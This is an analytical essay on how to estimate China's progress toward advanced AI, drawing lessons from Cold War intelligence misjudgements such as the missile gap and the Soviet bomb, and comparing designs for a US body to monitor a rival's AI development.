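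Investment indicates how much a country may be able to build in the next few years. The Next Web (2026) reported private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. That ratio overstates the difference because much Chinese money comes through state-guided funds. Recorded Future estimates that these funds invest about $16 billion a year in companies that are probably working on AI. Adding that to the Chinese figure lowers the ratio to about ten to one, though it may count some private money twice. Recorded Future also estimates, with low confidence, that central government spending is several billion dollars a year.

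Hiring shows where a country is putting its skills, but broad statistics are slow to appear. TIME reports that the share of top Chinese-trained researchers who work in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022, based on authors at a leading AI conference, but those data were four years old by 2026. News of individual moves arrives sooner. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the investment firm Shanda recruited a Tsinghua University professor in August 2025 to build a company pursuing AGI. Observers can infer the company's goal from such a hire, but can learn little about its chances of success.

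### Searching the scientific literature

Research papers describe the work itself, which chip counts can't do. In *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), Hannas, Chang and colleagues described work at about 30 Chinese organisations that might lead to general AI, and built a prototype system for monitoring it. They also used organisations' public statements to identify 20 that had an AGI focus.

A year later, CSET compared those statements with published research. Its analysts searched databases of papers, including China's largest, using Chinese and English terms for about a dozen topics, such as reasoning, memory and learning from few examples. Specialists removed irrelevant results. The analysts then searched for more papers using the remaining papers' authors, subject codes and funding codes, and finished with 850 papers from 2018 to 2022.

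Seventeen of the 20 organisations appeared in the collection, averaging 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and 61 papers discussed AGI without addressing a specific technical problem. CSET concluded that China was genuinely working towards general AI.

The study is good evidence that such research existed and involved many people. But the analysts selected papers for relevance and excluded thousands on routine applications, so the collection can't show what share of Chinese research aimed at AGI. They also didn't run the same search for another country. Many of the topics, including computer vision and robot navigation, attract researchers with no interest in AGI.

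CSET also found that five Beijing institutions accounted for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the collection. The 587 is the sum of the institutions' separate totals, so it appears to count their joint papers more than once, and the true share is probably lower.

Papers are also a late indicator. Those in the collection dated from 2021 on average, and the study came out in 2023. The 12 most prolific institutions were all universities or research institutes, whereas the models that later surprised American companies came from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Tsinghua University ranked third, and according to Recorded Future, its staff and graduates founded Moonshot and three other leading start-ups. The search therefore identified an important source of talent, but not which companies would draw on it.

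### Rivals on a different technical path

Hannas and Chang warn that comparisons of language models could miss a breakthrough by another route. Chip counts could miss it too, because CSET expects research modelled on human thinking to reduce the compute that AI needs.

Chinese governments are paying for such work. Johnson cites a 2023 Beijing city policy that supported new paths to AGI through brain-inspired AI and embodied AI (AI joined to robots and other physical systems). Shanghai included both in a 2025 programme. Chan told Congress that local governments had helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data, and that the Chinese company Unitree said it had made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If a robot trained on that data learned to handle unfamiliar objects and places, the advance might be important, but it would not change the company's score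 on a coding test.

Evaluators could add tests of physical skill and of learning from few examples, but a method nobody has thought of is harder to prepare for. Hannas and colleagues listed five theoretical routes to general AI. They acknowledged that there were no metrics for measuring progress and that they might have missed a transformative project in a provincial laboratory.

### What Beijing wants

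Whether a country can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a separate question from whether it has made doing so a priority. Johnson argues that AGI has become central to the Chinese government's strategy. His best evidence is a 2023 policy from Beijing's city government that pooled computing power, funded research on large models and named AGI as a goal.

Johnson's evidence about the national government is weaker. President Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", but he was speaking about AI in general. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 set targets up to 2035. The passages Johnson quotes from it concern scientific models, AI agents and the use of AI throughout the economy, and do not contain the term AGI.

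Hannas and colleagues found that the Chinese term for AGI covers any more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above the human level. In 2023, for example, Inner Mongolia held a "general AI" competition for practical applications, which attracted more than 120 companies. Counting how often the term appears in official documents would therefore exaggerate the state's interest in human-level AI.

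Chan's evidence that Beijing puts adoption first includes national programmes to bring AI into factories, hospitals and schools, and the priority the latest Five-Year Plan gives to embodied AI. He also points to the efficiency of Chinese models, but attributes it largely to a shortage of chips and money. A company with few chips has to use them efficiently whatever it hopes to build, so the efficiency of its models is weak evidence of its aims.

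Decisions that require Beijing to give something up are more informative. When the United States approved sales of the H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off on buying it to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. A government determined to reach AGI as soon as possible would probably have taken the chips. The refusal fits a slower effort that the United States could not cut off by stopping exports. Beijing most likely wants very capable AI but has not put it ahead of self-sufficiency and economic growth. Some companies are more ambitious than the state, and Alibaba's chief executive has called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

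Beijing could change its priorities much faster than it could build chip factories. Its current priorities help predict what China will do over the next year, while its compute limits what it could do if those priorities changed. If officials began moving scarce chips from ordinary users to a single training project, or accepted imports they had previously refused, that would be good evidence that priorities had changed.

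### What a secret state programme would need

A secret Chinese state programme as large as OpenAI's research effort in 2025 would need about 850,000 H100-equivalents, almost half of what ChinaTalk finds inside China. At the efficiency of the Bayin Ulanqab site, that much computing power would use about 1.5 gigawatts, the same as seven sites of that size.

A programme on this scale would be hard to hide. Satellite images would show the buildings and their cooling equipment. Huawei's known customers would receive far fewer chips than it produced, and Chinese AI companies would have to ration their services or delay new models. Many well-known researchers would have to change jobs or stop publishing.

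A small programme could escape notice. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with 1 million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, so one such run needs only tens of thousands of H100-equivalents. That many chips would fit in a single data centre, and the uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips alone is far larger. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, so repeating it would leave the programme years behind. To threaten the American lead, a small programme would need either a much more efficient method or a strong existing model, such as Kimi K3, to improve.

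The state could also take over a leading company. The data centres and staff would already be in place, so satellite images might show nothing new. The company would probably stop releasing models, its researchers would publish less, and its customers might lose access to compute. Each of these signs has innocent explanations, such as a shortage of chips or a decision to keep models private for profit. Analysts would have better grounds for suspicion if several signs appeared together while the company's data centres kept running at full power.

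## What past misjudgements of rivals show

During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments set the pace of several weapons programmes by what they believed a rival was doing. Historians can now compare those beliefs with what the rival had. The United States overestimated German work on an atomic bomb and later the Soviet missile force, but expected the first Soviet atomic test years later than it happened. The two superpowers also misjudged each other's biological weapons programmes.

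### The German atomic bomb

In 1939 many physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. They had little direct evidence of a German weapons programme, but they knew that German scientists had been the first to split the nucleus of a heavy element, and they saw no reason why Germany should lose that head start. That August, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American effort. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and the resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of national income in its peak year.

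Germany decided against a comparable programme in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay that draws mainly on Richard Rhodes' history of the bomb and a memoir by the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg. The Germans expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, their leading nuclear physicist, also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article about the Soviet programme, remarks in passing that Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1942 decision.

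The detection lag was more than two years. In late 1944 the Alsos mission, an American team that investigated German nuclear research as the Allied armies advanced, found that Germany had no bomb. That autumn the physicist Joseph Rotblat heard from a British colleague that there was no German programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. He was the only scientist to resign for that reason, although a reader replying to Belfield points out that the others at Los Alamos had the same information. The project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered.

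### The first Soviet atomic test

In October 1946, American intelligence analysts expected the Soviet Union to acquire an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury observes that further analysis had made the forecast more precise but less accurate. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years, according to War on the Rocks.

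The analysts based their forecast mainly on uranium supply. Pre-war geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western export controls were supposed to keep it short of equipment. The analysts also assumed that Soviet scientists would work through the same stages as the Americans at about the same speed.

The analysts trusted an old estimate of Soviet uranium ore reserves over newer and better evidence. From December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium for shipment to the Soviet Union. It was soon sending 30 tons a month, while the United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons a month was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged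 that the shipments pointed to two large reactors, but they argued that known Soviet ore reserves could not support such a project.

American officials therefore thought they had several more years as the only nuclear power. The responsible office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, but none was devoted to the Soviet bomb. The Air Force did prepare for an earlier test, and by spring 1949 its aircraft were regularly collecting air samples that might contain radioactive debris.

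The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the date the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had judged most probable. It had found usable ore in the Urals and recruited German specialists. Its spies in the Manhattan Project also saved it a year or two, according to Burr (2009). On 3 September, filters on an American weather plane picked up radioactivity, which set off the detection system's 112th alert. The previous 111 had natural causes. Scientists confirmed the test, and President Truman announced it on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date.

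The CIA's director told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which was roughly true of the earliest possible date but not of the most probable one. The following April, the interagency report NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending, partly in response to the Soviet test. Soviet leaders had kept the test secret because they feared the United States would speed up its arms programme in response.

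### The missile gap

In November 1957, just after the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's CIA history volume, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. In July 1955 American observers counted 28 new long-range bombers at a Moscow air show, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They estimated production from the factory's floor space, assuming that it ran two shifts and would become more efficient, and added a second factory that they expected the Soviets to build. This gave about 500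 bombers by the early 1960s, the number that American studies suggested the Soviets would need to attack the United States.

CIA economists then studied photographs of the bombers' tail numbers. They found numbers ending in 10 to 14 and in 20 to 24, but none ending in 15 to 19. This implied that the factory built bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The two sides were still arguing when Sputnik was launched. The agencies dropped their forecast of 500 bombers but kept their assumptions about Soviet aims, and forecast 500 missiles instead.

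The missile forecast soon came into doubt because the Soviets were testing so little. An expert panel had expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The agencies lowered their forecasts in February 1960 and again in June 1961. The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers the CIA later established.

| Date | Main estimate, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Main estimate, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Actual launchers |
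|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 91 |

The United States responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. President Eisenhower resisted calls to do more. He had asked an aide to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the new missile gap. But he accepted more risk to get better information. After stopping U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months, he allowed them again as political pressure grew. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites.

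Satellites replaced the planes that summer. The first successful Corona mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles. By September analysts had enough satellite coverage to lower their estimate to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. Belfield dates the correction to June, but as the table shows, the main estimate that month was still 50 to 100. At the time the United States had about 40 ICBMs.

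### Soviet biological weapons

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union believed that the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed it would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The Soviets had little evidence of cheating beyond American skill in the relevant science. They signed the treaty and then broke it with what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history.

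In fact, President Nixon had announced the end of the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its weapons. Inspections could have reassured the Soviets and let other countries check on them, but the Biological Weapons Convention provided for none. The Soviet programme stayed largely hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

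The belief in American cheating was probably not the only cause. Belfield adds that the Soviet programme's military and industrial backers gained from its growth and influenced what the leadership thought it needed. They had little reason to look for evidence that the Americans had stopped.

### What the cases have in common

American analysts could underestimate a weapon and then overestimate it within months. David (2020) describes how the United States missed almost every important Soviet missile breakthrough up to 1957, including the first ICBM tests. The surprise then led forecasters to overestimate Soviet missile progress. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) attributes the crisis partly to the impression that the Soviet successes of 1957 made on analysts, politicians and the public.

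Analysts filled gaps in the evidence with assumptions about Soviet ore in the 1940s and about Soviet aims in the 1950s. Routinely doubting the rival would not have corrected this. The head of US naval intelligence doubted Soviet science so much that for years he refused to believe the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, yet the Army and Navy had the most accurate missile forecasts.

High forecasts helped the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, and Senator Stuart Symington, who wanted an issue for the 1960 election. Symington got some of his figures from an executive at Convair, which made American ICBMs. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that the country was losing the missile race, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. But low forecasts equally suited the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. The CIA had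 no missiles to buy, yet its forecasts were also far too high. An estimate that benefits someone should be checked carefully, but the benefit does not show whether the estimate is right.

Secrecy made the estimates harder to check. Senators did not know about the U-2 flights or how much the agencies disagreed. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, received only the Air Force's figures after 1958. Its strategists tried to be cautious by testing their conclusions against attacks with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, but they did not know that some agencies were predicting only 50.

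Arguing further over the same evidence settled very little. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range. The Air Force replied that the missiles must be somewhere the U-2 had not flown, and the next estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. Only a method that covered most of the country could show that the missiles were not there. Air sampling similarly ended the debate over the Soviet bomb. Collection alone is not enough, however. The evidence about calcium from Bitterfeld arrived in good time, but analysts explained it away.

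Correcting an estimate did not by itself slow a programme either. Early in 1961, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, caused an uproar by telling reporters that the Soviets probably had no more ICBMs than the United States, according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. The missile programme continued. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended 150 more Minuteman ICBMs and six more missile submarines for the 1963 budget, at a total cost of about $2.5 billion. The White House adviser Carl Kaysen argued that the planned force was based on an exaggerated estimate, but he had little effect, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare.

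An official comment published by the State Department noted that McNamara's arguments for the force kept changing while the numbers stayed the same. One explanation it offered was that he chose the smallest force the armed services would accept. Still, Bird and Bird credit the correction with giving the government a sounder basis for its purchases in 1962 and 1963. The Soviet build-up was also real. By mid-1964 American analysts put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers, according to State Department records. The forecast of 140 to 200 for mid-1961 was badly wrong about the date, but the Soviets reached that number about three years later.

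### How far the comparison with AI holds

Missile launchers can be seen from above, and atomic explosions in the open air leave debris that drifts across borders, but a more capable AI model produces no comparable evidence. Satellites can find data centres, but estimating a rival's models from its chips is more like the Air Force's attempt to estimate Soviet bombers from factory floor space. The Air Force measured the factory fairly well but wrongly assumed that the Soviets would use the space as fully as possible. An analyst who assumes that every Chinese AI chip is being used to develop a frontier model could make the same mistake.

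Outsiders can assess AI more easily than they could Soviet weapons, though, because developers publish or sell much of what they make. No American had seen a Soviet ICBM when the CIA tried to work out its size from radar and radio signals. In 1959 CIA analysts accepted Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact. A Chinese company that exaggerates what its model can do risks exposure within days of release. A four-year error like the one about the Soviet bomb is therefore very unlikely for released models. The Cold War comparison fits much better for models that a rival keeps to itself.

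The United States also had time to recover from its mistake about the bomb. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable atomic weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. A developer can copy a finished AI model at once and run as many copies as its chips allow, so discovering a rival's breakthrough a month late might matter more in AI. The delay before mass production did not make the 1949 surprise harmless, since Burr also writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South.

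The atomic bomb resembles AI in how much a follower can learn from the leader. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which dropped out, and the project's secrets then helped the Soviet Union. Belfield thinks the Soviets caught up in four years only because of espionage, while Burr makes the weaker claim that it saved them a year or two. On either account, the American sprint also sped up the bomb program of a country it was not aimed at. Chinese AI developers can also learn from American models legally, so an unnecessary sprint might shorten the American lead it was meant to protect.

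### Whether the cases argue against racing

Belfield fears that AI researchers could repeat what happened with the German bomb and the missile gap. In both cases, talented people who wanted to prevent a catastrophe helped speed up a dangerous technology because they thought they were in a race. Einstein and Ellsberg each later called his part the greatest mistake of his life. Belfield wants AI researchers to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they support a sprint of their own.

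It is uncertain how much harm these mistakes did. Belfield suggests that the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade and that the missile gap brought ICBMs forward by about five years. The second figure looks too high, because the Soviets tested an ICBM before the Americans did and were testing two newer models by the spring of 1961. The United States would have had good reason to build its own anyway.

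Several readers objected to the essay. One thought it relied on hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Another pointed out that Belfield had built the argument on two overestimates and hardly discussed cases such as the Soviet bomb, where the Americans thought they had more time than they did. Belfield conceded that the scientists were arguably right to start, and said the essay was a cautionary tale that made no claim about whether overestimates or underestimates are more common. Four well-known cases cannot settle that question, because historians write more about dramatic mistakes than about estimates that turned out roughly right.

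The Soviet surprises are a good argument for watching a rival closely, but a weaker one for racing against it. Before August 1949, the United States paid too little attention to the evidence it already had, and building bombs faster would not have fixed that. Belfield's standard, however, could lead a country to act too late. In 1939, nobody could have been highly confident about whether Germany was trying to build a bomb, and waiting for confidence would have meant betting that it was not.

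The decisions of 1944 and 1961 are harder to defend, because by then the United States knew that its rival was less advanced than it had feared, yet it carried on largely as before. Thousands of people now had jobs, budgets and reputations tied to the programmes. A government that speeds up AI development on uncertain evidence could reduce this problem by stating at the start what finding about its rival would make it slow down.

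## Setting up an organisation to monitor a rival

A government can promise to slow down if its rival is less advanced than it feared, but the promise means little unless somebody keeps monitoring the rival's progress. Hannas and Chang complained in 2023 that American efforts to follow Chinese technology were "short-term, sporadic, and forgotten days after they are published". To set a pace, the United States would need a regular estimate of how advanced China's best developers are, how fast they are moving and how cautious they are. Officials would need to receive it in time to change their decision.

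### What the estimate has to contain

How often the estimate should appear depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, both countries have been moving at the same speed, and China doubles its speed the day after an estimate comes out. The lead then shrinks by a month every month. If estimates are annual, China catches up after six months and is six months ahead when the next estimate appears. If they are quarterly, the United States still leads by three months at the next review, or by two if the analysts need another month to write up their findings.

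Testers can measure a new model within weeks, as CAISI did in May 2026 with a model that DeepSeek had released in April. Chip supplies, construction and hiring change more slowly, so a quarterly review of China's speed is probably enough. Caution is the hardest of the three to judge. Analysts could record how long Chinese companies test their models, how they react to bad results and what regulators demand of them, but much of this happens in private.

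Analysts should give a range and a date with every figure. For example, they might report that the best released Chinese models are four to eight months behind, that China's speed has probably not changed since the last quarter, and that they have too little evidence to judge its caution. They should also state what new evidence would change each conclusion, and keep a record of how their forecasts turn out, so that officials know how much to trust new ones.

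The analysts also need to know how far American companies have got, including with unreleased models. An agency that looks only at foreign countries can't provide this information.

### The proposed analysis centre

*Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, by Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues, had already proposed a national centre in 2020 like the one Hannas and Chang asked the Senate for. It would be a federal body that followed science and technology worldwide using only open sources. It would also be independent, like the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's basic research.

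They had two reasons for keeping the organisation out of the intelligence agencies. The first was that the agencies put their money and prestige into secret collection and treat open sources as only an "enabler" of it. Hannas told the House in 2023 that agencies receive their budgets for particular kinds of secret collection, such as intercepting signals or running human sources, so open-source work has no strong advocate inside them. The second was that the agencies rank science and technology below terrorism, economics, foreign leaders and military intentions.

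The other reason was legal. Chhabra and colleagues argued that Title 50, the part of federal law that covers the intelligence agencies, inhibits them from sharing information with outsiders and from comparing foreign capabilities with American ones. If that is right, the agencies with the most information about China are badly placed to estimate the gap, because the estimate requires that comparison.

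The centre would have helped the government decide which research to fund or drop, find useful foreign partners, detect unwanted transfers of technology, guide hiring, forecast developments and plan for the long term. Partner organisations could have passed its findings on to companies and universities. Hannas and Chang added a further purpose, setting the pace of AI, in 2023. But a centre responsible for all of science might give AI only a small share of its attention.

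Chhabra and colleagues gave no headcount or budget for the centre, but they cited a precedent, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media during the Cold War and no longer exists. The service shows that open-source work can be valuable, but it was part of the CIA, so it doesn't show that the work has to take place outside the intelligence agencies.

According to Hannas and Chang, Senate and House committees found the idea attractive but hard to carry out, mainly because of "ownership". They did not elaborate, but the centre's design suggests a reason. Many departments would have used the centre, but none would have had much reason to pay for it from its own budget. The intelligence agencies had the experience but would not have controlled the centre, and in the view of Chhabra and colleagues, the Defense and Energy departments had failed to develop strong open-source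 capabilities of their own.

Hannas offered a compromise in September 2023. If the centre could not be outside the intelligence agencies, it could be a separate unit directly under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them. This would settle who owned the centre but would probably bring back the legal limits the original plan was meant to avoid. Senator Michael Bennet introduced a bill for a similar body the same year.

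The argument over ownership may have received too much attention. Mercado (2005), then a CIA analyst, argued in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets* that money and people matter more than whether the government creates a centre. He compared merging the existing open-source offices without new funds to a poor man combining his small bank accounts. The warning applies to any new organisation staffed mainly by officials from existing ones.

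### Where the staffing and open-source figures come from

Hannas and Chang estimated that the United States had "probably fewer than 100" analysts with the language skills to follow Chinese science and technology, compared with some 100,000 people in China who monitor foreign science. The American figure appears to be their own. Their footnote refers to their 2021 study of the Chinese system, and in its summary they describe the American counterpart as "much smaller" but give no number.

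The Chinese figure has a better source, a 2019 article by Zeng Jianxun in a Chinese journal on scientific and technical information, but it is still uncertain. In September 2020 Chhabra and colleagues put the number at "more than 60,000", and in January 2021 CSET put it at some 100,000. Hannas worked on both publications. China is very unlikely to have hired 40,000 people in four months, so the two numbers presumably come from different sources or definitions.

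The ratio of 1,000 to one also compares different kinds of staff. The American figure covers only China specialists who can read Chinese, while the Chinese figure covers collectors, analysts and field operatives who follow the whole world, some of whom help to acquire foreign technology as well as report on it. CSET replies that an American centre would have to keep track of those acquisitions, which narrows the difference in workload. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make the two headcounts comparable.

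The United States almost certainly has far fewer people doing this work, but the ratio is no guide to how many it needs for AI alone. Hannas described his team at CSET as small, and CSET analysts collected and read 850 Chinese papers on general AI. Continuously following a few dozen companies and laboratories would take a larger team, but far fewer than 100,000 people.

The claim that open sources provide 85 percent of scientific intelligence is less well supported than the staffing figures. Hannas and Chang say only that the figure is used in the United States and China, and cite no study. Mercado reports surveys that put the share of open sources in all government intelligence at anywhere from 35 to 95 percent.

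China's use of a similar number is not independent support, because China and the United States may be repeating the same old estimate. A Chinese manual for intelligence collectors claims that open sources can supply about 80 percent of the intelligence the Chinese military needs, according to the Taipei Times (1999). But a newspaper report reposted by Information Security News quotes Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, who wrote the manual, as attributing the figure to what people believe "in foreign countries". Allen Dulles, later the head of the CIA, had given a Senate committee the same figure in 1947, and he was counting information from diplomats and military attachés.

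The percentage is also unclear, because analysts could count documents, facts or the usefulness of each fact, and get very different results. For setting a pace, the value of the missing information matters more than the amount. If open sources covered 85 percent of what US officials wanted to know, but the other 15 percent included the quality of China's unreleased models, they would still lack the information they needed most.

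### How China's system informs its leaders

Hannas and Chang date the Chinese system to 1956, and CSET traces its legal basis to 1958. The system is centrally directed but made up of many separate national and local organisations, staffed by experts in the fields they follow. These organisations turn to open sources first. CSET thinks language may be part of the reason, because the Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence".

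*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) reports that China stations science and technology diplomats in embassies and consulates in 52 countries. The diplomats watch for breakthroughs, look for investments that Chinese companies could make, and work as the overseas arm of a department of the science ministry. China's armed forces also buy open-source research, databases and satellite data from companies and universities (Recorded Future, 2023).

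The system's main advantage is its closeness to decision-makers. Its organisations work as extensions of the national and local governments. They keep in regular contact with the officials who use their reports, whom they call customers, and try to measure how well they serve them. Hannas and Chang say policymakers depend on the system for major decisions, and CSET adds that the system supported the development of China's nuclear weapons.

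These accounts rely heavily on documents by people inside the system, who have reason to stress its importance. Some insiders have been much more critical. In *A Brief History of the Development of Collection Work*, a chapter of their manual from around 1990, Huo and Wang counted about 4,000 intelligence organisations and complained that they overlapped, coordinated badly and guarded their own libraries. The organisations collected a lot of material that few people used, while people working on economic development struggled to find what they needed. Many people saw a collector as someone who ordered books and ticked them off a list.

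Much may have changed since then, and the attention to customers that CSET describes could be a response to these failings. But the criticism is another reason not to infer too much from the figure of 100,000. The accounts also don't show how accurately China has judged the progress of American AI. The United States could copy the close contact between analysts and officials while employing far fewer people.

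### What the United States has built

Several American organisations now do part of this monitoring. CAISI comes closest to regularly measuring China's position, because it has tested a series of Chinese models soon after their release and published the results. It is unconfirmed whether CAISI has a legal duty to do this, what role the government's 2025 AI Action Plan gives the intelligence agencies, and whether recent defence and intelligence acts require those agencies to follow foreign AI. These questions matter because a later administration could drop a practice more easily than a legal duty.

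A 2020 law requires the US intelligence agencies to report each year on threats in general. The March 2026 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), concentrates on threats over the next year and, judging by its contents page, devotes about one page to AI.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI and said it was spreading the technology at scale with the help of its talent, data and government funding. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that they also judged that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the world leader by 2030. Nobody could set a pace from these judgements, since China could be the most capable competitor whether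 it was two months behind or 20. The agencies offer policymakers more detail in classified form, so better estimates may exist.

Congress gets another annual report from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members both parties appoint. The 2026 edition ran to 705 pages, much of it on military, diplomatic and cyber activity, according to Gertz's *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns*. The commission does use open-source research. Its finding that the Chinese military was seeking advanced Nvidia chips drew on an April CSET study of Chinese military purchasing documents, according to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, an article by Syria's state news agency, SANA. But findings from April that reach Congress in November are too late for a country whose lead may be only four months.

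In January 2023 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit sought software from companies and universities to track rivals' work on AI, semiconductors and other technologies through open sources (Cooper, 2023, *DOD Innovation Unit Requests Commercial Open Source Intelligence Tools*). The request called open-source data "an underutilized resource" (Intelligence Community News, *DIU seeks solutions for Blue OSINT*). Software can search far more papers than people can read, but analysts still have to decide what to look for. Mercado also warned that contractors have other customers and are often unavailable when the government needs them most.

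A rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 may help with the largest gap in estimates of China's computing power, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to SANA, the rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify the end users. It is an export control, meant mainly to restrict access. It would improve the estimates only if the department passed the information to the analysts and the data centres reported honestly.

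These pieces do not yet provide continuous monitoring. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Theft is part of the calibration problem because a rival could steal a model and close a gap that otherwise looked safe.

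### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead.

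The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The task force's charter covers AI-related risks, the reporting of incidents such as breaches and hacks, and the government's ability to respond, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Published accounts of the charter do not mention measuring foreign progress.

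Clayton could order such monitoring anyway, since he already oversees the intelligence agencies. Hannas was also willing to place the analysis centre under his office, so the appointment could remove the old obstacle of who would own it.

However, he is now also responsible for keeping America first. This is a difficulty because the smaller an estimate makes America's lead over China, the stronger the case for the policy he is in charge of. He had already rejected a pause in developing more advanced models on 30 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. On 3 October, the day before Trump announced the appointment, he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

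That isn't evidence that Clayton would distort an estimate, and the analysts writing it may never feel any pressure. But the missile gap showed how easily forecasts can persist when they suit someone's purpose. Officials can reduce the risk by recording dissenting views and letting someone outside the task force review the evidence.

### Comparing the designs

The government could give the main responsibility to an open-source centre, a technical test body such as CAISI, or a classified unit inside the intelligence agencies. It could also commission a regular public report from any of them or from an outside group. The table roughly compares these options.

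| Design | Speed | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source centre | Days for news and tenders, months or years for research papers | Companies, research, spending and construction, but no unreleased models | High if it has its own budget and is outside the agencies that make policy | Low, mostly salaries |
| Technical test body | Weeks after a release | Released models only | Moderate, since outsiders can repeat its public tests but not its private ones | Moderate, for engineers and computing power |
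| Classified unit | Fast if it already has a good source, otherwise slow | Possibly unreleased models and private plans | Low, since few outsiders can check its work | High |
| Regular public report | Usually months | Only what its writers can publish | High if outsiders can check the evidence | Low |

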